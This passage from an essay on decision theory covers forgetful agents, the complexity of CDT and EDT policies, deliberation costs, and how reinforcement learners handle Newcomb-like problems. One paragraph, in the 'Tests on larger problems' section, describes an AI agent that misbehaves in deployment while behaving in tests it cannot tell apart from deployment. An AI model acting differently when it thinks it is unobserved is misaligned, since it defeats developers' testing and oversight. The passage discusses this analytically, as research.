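Demski's claim that CDT, EDT and updateless decision theory coincide for agents without memory relied on these pairs. A commenter on *CDT=EDT=UDT* refuted the claim by changing the payoffs. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and never exiting 2. The driver should keep going, because continuing with probability p has an expected value of 1 − p + 2p², which is highest at p = 1.

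CDT endorses this policy, but it also endorses two others. If the driver expects to follow policy p at the other exit, then exiting now is worth 1/(1 + p) to him and continuing now is worth 4p/(1 + p). A policy satisfies CDT if he never expects to gain by departing from it at a single exit. That leaves three policies:

| Probability of continuing | Worth before setting off | Exiting now, by CDT | Continuing now, by CDT |
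|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the top row, the driver always exits, so he knows that he is at the first exit. If he continued, he would expect to leave at the second and get 0, so he exits. In the middle row, he is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so he has no reason to change his odds of exiting, even though his policy is the worst he could have.

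EDT with halving endorses only p = 1. Whatever the driver's current policy, switching to probability q at both exits is worth 1 − q + 2q², which is largest at q = 1. The commenter thought it was crazy for CDT to approve of always exiting.

### Turning a forgetful agent's problem into a polynomial

The driver's expected payoff is a polynomial in p, and any forgetful agent's expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities it chooses. To get the polynomial, multiply the utility of each possible ending by the probabilities of the choices and chance events that lead to it, then add up the results. The driver's polynomial contains p² because he has to use the same p at both exits. If he could tell them apart, he could choose two separate probabilities and work backwards from the second exit. An agent that forgets nothing can find its best plan in polynomial time.

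The translation also works in reverse. For example, the polynomial 2x²y − 3xyz becomes a decision problem if x, y and z are an agent's probabilities of answering yes to questions X, Y and Z. The agent forgets each question as soon as it has answered. A fair coin picks one of the two terms. For the first, the agent answers X twice and Y once, and gains 4 if it always says yes. For the second, it answers each question once, and loses 6 if it always says yes. Its expected payoff is exactly 2x²y − 3xyz, so a method that finds the best plan for any forgetful agent can also maximise any polynomial of this kind, which is a well-known hard problem.

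Each standard of choice corresponds to a kind of high point on the polynomial's graph. The best advance plan is the highest point overall. An information set is a group of decision points that the agent can't tell apart, like the two exits. A policy satisfies EDT if no change confined to one information set, however large, would raise the polynomial's value. A policy satisfies CDT if it is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, where the polynomial doesn't slope upward in any permitted direction.

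CDT depends on the slope because it evaluates one choice at a time. If the driver who always exits starts continuing with probability 0.01, he loses 0.01 on average by missing the first exit and gains 0.0002 from drives on which he continues twice. CDT's calculation includes the loss but not the gain, because the gain requires continuing at both exits. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the slope in the direction of an action always equals the action's value according to CDT with thirding, multiplied by how often the agent expects to face the choice.

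In one of their examples, all three standards differ. The agent chooses between L, C and R, perhaps twice without knowing it, and may then choose between X and Y. Its expected utility is 5LRX + RY, where each letter stands for the probability of that action. Choosing C and X is worth 0 and satisfies CDT, because changing any single choice would not raise expected utility. Choosing R and Y is worth 1 and satisfies EDT. The best plan is to choose L or R with probability 1/2 each and then X, which is worth 1.25.

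The best policy always satisfies EDT, and any policy that satisfies EDT also satisfies CDT. Any method for finding a policy that satisfies EDT therefore also finds one that satisfies CDT, so satisfying CDT is never computationally harder than satisfying EDT.

### How hard each kind of policy is to find

Finding the best policy is NP-hard, because any method for doing so would also solve the host's puzzle about 300 guests. Suppose a questioner picks one of the host's rules at random and asks the agent whether each guest mentioned in the rule is coming. The agent doesn't know which rule was picked and forgets its earlier answers. It scores 1 if its answers satisfy the rule and 0 otherwise. Some policy has an expected score of 1 if and only if some guest list satisfies every rule.

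The best plan is hard even to approximate. Unless randomised methods can solve every problem in NP quickly, no algorithm can approximate the best plan's value as closely as one likes in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy required. This holds even for an agent with a single information set who makes only two choices, provided there can be many options to choose from. With a single information set, a policy satisfies EDT only if it is the best plan, so the result also applies to EDT.

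For CDT with thirding, the problem is complete for a class called CLS (continuous local search), which means it is as hard as any problem in the class. Every problem in CLS has a solution. One can prove this by imagining a walker on a smooth landscape who keeps going uphill until no step leads higher, but the proof doesn't limit how long the walk takes. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any CLS-complete problem, and there are good reasons to doubt that one exists. But no problem in CLS can be NP-hard unless every "no" answer to an NP problem has a short proof, which most complexity theorists don't believe.

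These results are about very precise solutions, where asking for one more digit of precision makes the problem's description only slightly longer. Walking uphill finds a rough solution in polynomial time, but each extra digit might multiply the number of steps by ten or a hundred. Where the walk ends also depends on where it starts. A driver who starts at p = 0.3 climbs to p = 1, but one who starts at p = 0.2 ends up at p = 0, where he always exits.

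The 2023 proof that the CDT problem belongs to CLS has a gap for agents who might face some choice extremely rarely, because tiny probabilities of reaching a choice can magnify errors in the agent's estimate of what it is worth. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Imperfect-Recall Games* by measuring a mistake by its expected loss before the agent starts. A loss of 1 in a situation with a probability of 0.001 then counts as 0.001. They think this suits AI agents and teams, but it makes approximate CDT more lenient. An agent can count as nearly satisfying the theory while making a choice that looks terrible to it when the rare situation arises.

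If an agent never faces the same information set twice in one run, CDT and EDT endorse the same policies and are equally hard to satisfy. The agent answering questions about guests is one example. Both theories endorse any guest list that the agent can't improve by changing its answer about one guest, even if a very different list would keep every rule. The theories differ in computational difficulty only when the agent is absentminded, meaning that, like the driver, it can't tell whether it has been in the same situation before.

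### Several players

The 2024 paper also shows that finding a policy that satisfies EDT is PLS-complete when each menu has a fixed maximum length. PLS is a class of problems that involve local search among separate options, such as guest lists. It contains CLS and is probably larger. The paper extends the comparison to games with several players, where a solution is a set of policies that gives no player a reason to change. For the best-plan column, the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by switching to any other policy.

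| | Best plan | EDT with halving | CDT with thirding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, high precision | NP-complete to tell whether a given payoff is achievable | PLS-complete for menus of fixed length | CLS-complete |
| One agent, moderate precision | As above | Polynomial time for menus of fixed length, but probably not in general | Polynomial time |
| Several players | Σ₂ᴾ-complete to tell whether a solution exists | Σ₂ᴾ-complete to tell whether a solution exists | PPAD-complete to find one |

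PPAD contains the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game where players don't forget. Σ₂ᴾ is probably much harder, since it includes problems that would still be difficult for a machine that could instantly solve any problem in NP.

The gap widens with several players because an EDT solution may not exist. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with a penalty shoot-out. In a simple version, an absentminded player chooses left or right twice. She scores if her choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way, but her shot goes wide if they differ. Suppose both players choose sides at random, so that she scores a quarter of the time. Under EDT, switching to "always left" changes both her choices and doubles her chance of scoring. But the goalkeeper would then dive left, so she should switch to "always right", and so on without end. Under CDT, changing one choice while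 the other stays random gains her nothing, so choosing at random is a solution. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, had already proved that such causal solutions always exist in finite games.

It is also easier to check whether a policy satisfies CDT than whether it satisfies EDT. Under CDT, a mixture of actions is worth the average of its parts, so one only has to compare the actions on each menu. Under EDT, a mixture may be better than every action in it, as it is for the driver who wants the second exit, and nobody knows a quick general test.

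### Tests on larger problems

Researchers had mostly analysed forgetful agents with pen and paper until *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested algorithms on 61 problems, some with millions of positions. A commercial program that looks for the best plan finished on only 17. Uphill methods, which look for policies that satisfy CDT, handled much larger problems. On one problem with about 7,000 positions, the commercial program took 96 seconds to reach a value that the uphill methods reached in 0.05 seconds.

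The uphill methods found the best plan on every problem where the commercial program had identified it, but those problems were all fairly small. On a random problem with about 42,000 positions, the commercial program ran out of time before finishing, but it had found a plan worth 0.69. Typical runs of the uphill methods reached between 0.55 and 0.65. The paper also constructs a case in which these methods end up arbitrarily far below the best plan.

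One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen to an AI agent. A developer tests the agent in simulation up to twice before deploying it, with an 80% chance of running each test. The agent can't tell a test from deployment. It gets 10 for misbehaving in deployment, 1 for behaving well there, and nothing if it misbehaves in a test. Always misbehaving is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and satisfies CDT, since behaving well on one occasion would lower this to 1.8. But the agent would get about 2.43 if it behaved well 55% of the time. A search that started from constant misbehaviour and accepted only small improvements would stay there.

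These experiments show that policies satisfying CDT are often quick to find and often good. They don't measure how much time an agent would save by following CDT instead of EDT, because they compare CDT with the best plan and include no method designed to satisfy EDT without finding that plan.

### What the difference could justify

The 2023 paper ends with the question of whether easier computation supports using the CDT standard, "at least for certain purposes". The 2024 paper raises the question of whether causal reasoning is more suitable for agents with limited computing power. Both questions are about use, and the results give some support for answering yes when an agent must quickly choose a policy for a huge problem.

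That support is limited, because these are again worst-case results, and because the advantage depends on a belief rule as well as a decision theory. The link between CDT and the polynomial's slope requires thirding, so a causal decision theorist who is a halver can't appeal to it. In the first version of the driver's problem, the slope isn't zero at the halver's answer of 0.74.

The results do not support the claim that CDT is correct. Its problem is easier partly because CDT accepts every policy EDT accepts and often others as well. A theory that permitted every policy would be easier still, since an agent could satisfy it without calculating anything, but nobody would count that in its favour. An evidential decision theorist can also use the causal search without accepting CDT. In the modified driver's problem, she could use CDT to find the three policies in the table, then use EDT to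 compare their values before setting off and choose p = 1.

Causal decision theorists can reply that all three policies in the table may be rational, and that a driver who always exits lacks only coordination. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), by Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, describes an approach that treats a forgetful player as a team whose members act independently on the player's behalf. Suppose two team-mates who can't communicate get 2 if both go right, 1 if both go left, and nothing if they go different ways. If each is sure the other will go left, it is sensible for each to go left, though both would be better off if both went right. The driver at the first exit is in a similar position if he is sure he would leave at the second.

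EDT has this problem too. If one forgetful agent makes both choices in the team's game and can tell them apart, going left twice is consistent with both EDT and CDT, even if the prize for going right twice rises from 2 to a million. Wei Dai ranked updateless decision theory above EDT with halving, and EDT with halving above CDT with thirding, by how well they coordinate. EDT coordinates choices that look the same to the agent, whereas updateless decision theory can also coordinate choices that look different.

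CDT also gives the driver the right advice before he sets off. Choosing a policy then affects what he does at both exits, so CDT recommends p = 1, and he will have no reason to abandon it on the road. He goes wrong only if he starts deliberating on the road while convinced that he always exits. An evidential decision theorist will answer that he shouldn't hold that conviction fixed, because continuing now would be excellent evidence that he continues at the other exit too. This is the same disagreement as in the case of the two identical programs, except that the correlation comes from memory loss instead of copying. The complexity results don't help to resolve it.

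If causal decision theorists want the driver to coordinate with himself on the road as well, they could require him to choose the best policy that satisfies CDT. But the best such policy is always the best advance plan, and Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether some policy that satisfies CDT is worth at least a given amount. This requirement would therefore remove CDT's computational advantage.

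## Ranking procedures by cost and performance

Complexity theory measures how long a calculation takes, but not how good the resulting choice is. Someone who wants convenience to count for as much as possible can score a procedure by the value of what it achieves minus the value of the time and other resources it uses. Thinking time is then a loss like any other, so there is no need for a separate principle that a good theory must be easy to use.

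### Counting the cost of thinking

Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) begins with a puzzle Savage posed in 1967 about betting on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, and the digit follows from the definition of π. A perfectly rational person would therefore have to work it out before betting, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Suppose the prize is $10 and the calculation costs $15. Working out the digit loses $5, whereas a guess has a one-in-ten chance of winning and is worth $1 on average. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without running into a paradox.

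In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary maximisation of expected utility, which he called type I rationality, from type II rationality, which also counts the cost of deliberation. A natural way to write the second is:

Net value of a procedure = expected utility of using it − cost of running it

On this formula, guessing the digit beats calculating it by $6.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that type II rationality can be harder to achieve than type I. An agent that wants the best series of calculations for each decision has to work out which series is best, and that may take longer than solving the original problem. They propose judging the agent's whole program instead. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program would do better, on average, when it runs on that machine in the environments the agent may meet. In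 symbols:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of everything that happens when program l runs on machine M in an environment drawn from E. Delays already affect what happens, so the formula doesn't subtract a separate penalty for computation time. For example, a chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would run out of time before making its first move, even though the search would eventually find a perfect one.

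Russell and Subramanian work out some simple cases, such as a machine that sorts mail. The machine has several procedures for reading an address, and the next letter may arrive before it finishes. If the arrival time is known, the machine should use the best procedure that finishes in time. If each second used lowers the result's value by a fixed amount, it should use the procedure with the highest quality after that deduction, which is the net-value formula again. If the arrival time is uncertain, a quicker procedure can be better than a higher-quality one. Suppose one procedure has quality 0.5 and takes five seconds, another has quality 0.7 and takes seven, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The slower procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.21. The quicker one finishes in time with probability 0.5,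 so its expected value is 0.25.

A processor twice as fast reverses this ranking. The slower procedure now finishes in time with probability 0.65 and is worth about 0.46, while the quicker one is worth about 0.38. A faster processor therefore changes which program the machine ought to run, but not which bin a letter belongs in.

### Deliberation costs as an excuse

Weirich lets the time and effort of deliberation affect the standard for the choice itself. He compares the usual model of rational choice, which assumes that deliberation takes no time or effort, to Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure and volume at constant temperature. Physicists drop the assumption of constant temperature by moving to a more general law, and he wants to generalize the model of choice in the same way.

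He uses "irrational" in its everyday sense, in which an irrational choice is blameworthy, so a good excuse can make a choice rational. A decision doesn't have to maximise utility if the agent can't identify one that does, or if the stakes don't justify the effort of looking. Suppose the student with ten revision plans would need three days to compare them properly, and her exam is in four days. She can reasonably pick a plan that looks decent. If a friend gives her a spreadsheet that compares them in a minute, she loses that excuse, so a convenient method raises the standard her choice has to meet.

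Weirich judges decisions here rather than procedures, and he doesn't reduce an act's value to account for the effort of thinking. His model also keeps part of the old idealisation by assuming that the agent can identify the relevant considerations effortlessly, and can weigh them effortlessly as long as there aren't too many.

On this view, convenience affects which choices are rational, which Bales and Railton's position would rule out. But an excuse is always for falling short of a standard, which a decision theory must supply. Weirich assumes CDT. An evidential decision theorist could accept his account of excuses but would excuse an exhausted agent for taking both of Newcomb's boxes, whereas Weirich would excuse her for taking only one.

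### A $500 calculation in Newcomb's problem

The formula for net value also depends on a decision theory, because it uses a procedure's *expected* utility. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's boxes can either follow the rule "take both" for free or pay $500 for a calculation that leads her to take only the opaque box.

Suppose the predictor has already made its prediction, and let p be her probability that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, the free rule is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 and the calculation p × $1,000,000 − $500, so the free rule is better by $1,500. Under EDT, using the calculation is evidence that the predictor expected her to take one box. The calculation is worth $990,000 − $500 = $989,500 and the free rule $11,000, so the calculation is better by $978,500.

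If she chooses a procedure before the predictor examines her, and the prediction depends on that choice, CDT gives the same answer as EDT, as it did about signing a contract to take one box.

| | Free rule | $500 calculation | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, after the prediction | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | p × $1,000,000 − $500 | Free rule, by $1,500 |
| EDT, after the prediction | $11,000 | $989,500 | Calculation, by $978,500 |
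| CDT or EDT, before the prediction | $11,000 | $989,500 | Calculation, by $978,500 |

The calculation costs $500 in every row, so its cost can't explain why the rankings differ. CDT would prefer the free rule by $1,000 after the prediction even if the calculation cost nothing, and EDT would prefer the calculation even if it cost $900,000.

Bounded optimality raises the same question, though less obviously. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, environments respond only to what the agent does, and the probability of each environment is the same for every program. If we apply this to Newcomb's problem and treat the full box as a feature of some environments, the program that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than the program that takes one. A designer who expects the predictor to read the program would want the probability of a full box to depend on the program, and the program that takes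 one box would then do better. The definition would have to change to give that answer, and the speed of the machine doesn't help us decide whether to change it.

### Deciding how to decide

In the blog post *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, Schwarz argues that if calculating has a cost, it never maximises expected utility, because the agent could have directly performed whichever act the calculation ends in. Someone who pays $500 for a calculation that ends in taking one box, for example, could have just taken one box and kept the $500. Or suppose going left has an expected utility of 6, going right has 10, and calculating reduces utility by 1. If the agent thinks the calculation is 70% likely to send her right, calculating has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 7.8, which is less than the 10 she would expect from going right at once.

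The argument assumes that the result of the calculation is independent of the state of the world. This assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees the results of calculations. But Schwarz's conclusion still holds as long as the predictor foresees direct choices equally well, since an evidential reasoner would be $500 better off taking one box without calculating.

One of two replies Schwarz considers is that calculating competes with other ways of deciding, such as trusting one's instincts, and not with acts such as going left. But then the agent has to choose a way of deciding, and it seems she would need a way of choosing that too. Schwarz asks why, if she can stop somewhere, she can't stop straight away and go left. Someone at a fork in the road does seem to have three options: go left, go right, or sit down and calculate.

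The other reply is that an ideal agent never calculates. The result follows from her probabilities and utilities, so if she knows those, she already knows the result. Someone who needs to calculate either doesn't know her own beliefs and desires or has incoherent probabilities. If her probabilities are incoherent, it is unclear whether she should maximise expected utility. This is a serious problem for the net-value formula, which uses expected utility to judge the agents who need to calculate. Schwarz concludes that we need a good model of such agents before we can say when they should calculate.

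In Lipman's model, an agent can treat both answers to a question as possible even when one is logically impossible, and a calculation is treated as an observation that rules one out. For example, she can take either $100 or a mystery prize, which is nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number, so the answer follows from what she knows. If she gives each answer a 50% chance, the mystery prize is worth $100 to her. If she tests the number first, she can take the larger prize, so her choice is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $200 = $150. She should therefore pay up to $50 for the test. Schwarz's argument doesn't apply to her, because the result of her calculation depends on one of the things she is unsure about.

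She may also be unsure how long the test will take, or whether her computer can run it. She could buy a book on algorithms to find out, but then she has to decide whether the book is worth the money. Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, points out that in daily life people stop at some level, and that the problem is to explain why stopping is rational. Holly Smith asked in the title of a 1991 paper whether there is a regress problem at all. Her later book has a similar hierarchy, with precepts for ranking guides and maxims for ranking precepts.

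Lipman answers by proving that the hierarchy has, in a sense, a top level. The bottom level contains only the agent's acts. The next adds every procedure for reducing her uncertainty about the acts, the one after that adds procedures for reducing her uncertainty about those procedures, and so on. Lipman looks for a level at which there is nothing left to add. Going through all the finite levels usually isn't enough, because a procedure might do one calculation that first becomes available at level one, then one from level two, and so on without end, and such a procedure doesn't belong to any finite level.

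So Lipman combines all the finite levels, adds the new procedures that this makes possible, and keeps going, using the transfinite ordinals, a system of numbers for counting past infinity. He proves that if there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how much one calculation can reveal, the process eventually reaches a level that already contains every further way of thinking about the problem. He holds that we then have to assume the agent chooses whatever option she perceives as best, even if her perceptions are badly wrong. Only the theorist, not the agent, goes through the levels.

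This answers Savage's worry about paradox well, since it shows that one can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing the best procedure. It is less useful for advising that agent. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that decision problems so high in the hierarchy have much to do with the ones limited agents face. The proof also doesn't specify how an agent's perceptions determine which option is best, so two agents could agree about every level and still disagree about the $500 calculation because one follows CDT and the other EDT.

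Thorstad compares three less abstract approaches. One comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Many of his successors conclude that an act is rational if a rational procedure produced it. Thorstad tests this on a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Thorstad thinks their belief is irrational, and so is a bet based on it, even though they may have been right not to check, since checking every quick answer would take too much effort.

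Another approach is to settle for an act that is good enough. Jon Elster suggested stopping the regress this way, by deciding at some level not to deliberate further. Thorstad replies that acting without deliberation doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result, and that people can also deliberate about what counts as satisfactory. Making "good enough" the standard for rational acts would also allow someone selling a house to turn down a higher offer that would cost her nothing to accept.

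Thorstad judges each level separately. Booking a hotel room is rational if no other booking has a higher expected utility. Taking the first room that meets a list of requirements is a rational way to search if no other way of searching has a higher expected utility, counting the effort of searching. A rational search can therefore end in an irrational booking. People can respond to only the first few levels, and at higher ones it may be best to do nothing, because the thinking would take more effort than it was worth.

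This seems to me the most convincing account of what makes stopping rational, though it doesn't tell anyone when to stop.

It also counts the $500 cost of thinking against buying the calculation, not against taking one box. But at each level, somebody still has to choose between the causal and evidential ways of working out expected utility.

### What reinforcement learners learn

One might try to avoid these difficulties by building agents that use different procedures, having them face the boxes many times, and comparing how much they end up with. This would be similar to Cotton-Barratt's proposal to rank heuristics by performance.

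Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate for a procedure that takes little computation. The program tries various acts, receives a numerical reward each time, and comes to choose the acts that have earned the highest rewards. In its simplest form, it needs only a running average for each act, with no causal diagram or beliefs about the predictor.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what such learners do when rewards depend on the agent's policy (the probabilities with which it chooses its acts) as well as on its act. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. If the car switches at random between careful and aggressive driving each day, other drivers can't tell which to expect, and careful driving will probably look better. But once people know that a type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it.

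In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor knows the agent's policy but can't foresee the outcome when the agent randomises. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability q, that box is full with probability q. Taking one box then pays 10q on average, and taking both pays 10q + 5. The policy therefore pays 5 + 5q on average, so the best policy is always to take one box, which pays 10.

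A learner that keeps exploring won't settle on taking one box. Suppose it takes one box 90% of the time and both boxes the other 10%. It averages 9 for one box and 14 for both, so it switches. Once it takes both boxes 90% of the time, the averages fall to 1 and 6, but taking both still earns 5 more. The learner then earns about half what it could have.

Bell and colleagues prove a general result that explains this. If a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the act with the highest estimate, any policy it settles on is ratifiable, meaning that every act it takes is the best available given that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. But if the learner stops exploring, it may never find out how well taking both boxes would pay, and it can keep taking only one.

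The usual version of the problem gives the opposite result. If the predictor foresees each act with 99% accuracy, including the exploratory ones, taking one box averages 9.9 and taking both averages 5.1, so the same learner learns to take one box. Its running averages are evidential expected utilities in this version. In the other version, random exploration breaks the link between the act and the prediction, as randomization does in a medical trial, and the averages lead the learner to the causal choice. The learner does the same amount of computation in both versions, so how little computation it needs doesn't determine which choice it learns.

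The earlier paper *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested ordinary reinforcement learners on a robot's version of Newcomb's problem and a Prisoner's Dilemma. In both, they learned the choice with the highest expected utility, because they maximise cumulative reward. The paper suggests looking to causal decision theory for situations where that choice is undesirable. It measured success by total reward, and a causal decision theorist can accept that the learners received this reward without agreeing that each choice was right.

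Learners don't always settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues use a case called Death in Damascus, in which Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in and waits there. The best policy is to choose between the cities at random, but a learner that nearly always picks the act with the higher estimated value can't settle on it. A learner that randomises according to how close the estimated values are can settle on it if its choices become less random slowly enough.

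Bell and colleagues tested this on a lopsided version of Death in Damascus, in which surviving is worth 10 and meeting Death is worth 5 in Aleppo but nothing in Damascus. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and it is also the only ratifiable one. They ran the learner for 5,000 rounds, at least 20,000 times for each rate of becoming decisive, and found that it reliably learned the best policy if it became decisive slowly enough. They also tried rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss, and the learners kept cycling between moves. They suspect that the learners never settle down in this game, but haven't proved it.

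The measure of success throughout is a policy's expected reward, including its effect on what other agents do. A causal decision theorist should accept this measure for deciding which policy to install in a car, because installing it affects how other drivers behave, but she doesn't have to accept that a learner makes a mistake when it takes both boxes. Bell and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable.

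One could instead design a learner that estimates the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues say this avoids the problem in principle, but nobody yet knows how practical it is. Even with two acts, there are infinitely many policies to evaluate, so the method that performs better on this measure may well be less convenient.

### Tests in which the scoring favours an answer

Sometimes the reward depends on a decision theory. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who scores each act by its expected utility. Two decision theories then guide the agent, its own and the overseer's. Suppose the overseer scores the options in Newcomb's problem before anyone opens the boxes, and thinks there is an even chance that the opaque box is full. If the overseer follows CDT, taking one box scores 500,000 and taking both scores 501,000. The agent will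 take both, whichever theory it follows, because that gets the higher score. The higher score is not evidence for CDT, because the overseer used CDT to calculate it.

Other tests reward agents for what they would have done in different circumstances. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that simulates the agent after each act to find out whether it would have acted the same way if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent gets a reward of 1 if so and −1 if not. An agent that notices this pattern and starts ignoring its rewards may still fail the test, because its rewards led it to ignore them. The total reward measures how well the agent's dispositions suit this environment. A causal decision theorist can agree that some dispositions do better here, just as she can agree that, before the prediction, it is better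 to be a one-boxer.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares learners by their worst-case performance. It presents Newcomb's problem as a case where causal and evidential agents both misrepresent the causal structure of their environment. Switching from average to worst-case reward doesn't make the measure neutral between the theories. If the opaque box could be empty whatever the agent does, taking both boxes guarantees $1,000 and taking one guarantees nothing. If only correct predictions are considered, taking one guarantees $1,000,000 and taking both guarantees $1,000. Causal decision theorists have no reason to accept the second set of cases for someone whose box is already full or empty.

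### Evolutionary contests

Evolutionary models compare types of agent by how quickly they spread. Suppose one agent in a thousand takes one box, the rest take both, and each agent has offspring of its own type in proportion to its winnings. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000, so the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers grows ninetyfold each generation. After two generations, about 89% of the population take one box. Charging one-boxers $500 for their calculation would make almost no difference.

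The outcome depends on whether the predictor can tell the types apart. If it can't, and fills half the boxes at random, one-boxers average $500,000 and two-boxers average $501,000. The ratio of two-boxers to one-boxers then grows by 0.2% each generation and doubles about every 350 generations.

Albert and Heiner took an evolutionary approach to Newcomb's problem in 2001. Bell and colleagues group this work with models that assign values directly to policies, or to whatever the agent chooses. In these models, agents usually come to follow the available policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

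A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, because an agent's type is in place before the prediction and influences it. The contest is about as strong an argument as the argument from riches, and she can reply to it in the same way.

The designer of a contest also decides which problems the agents face. EDT would outcompete CDT in a population that met only Newcomb's predictor. If the agents instead met only the honest researcher who demands money from those willing to pay, EDT agents would keep paying him and CDT agents would spread. With a mixture of the two problems, the winner would depend on how often each came up and how much money was at stake.
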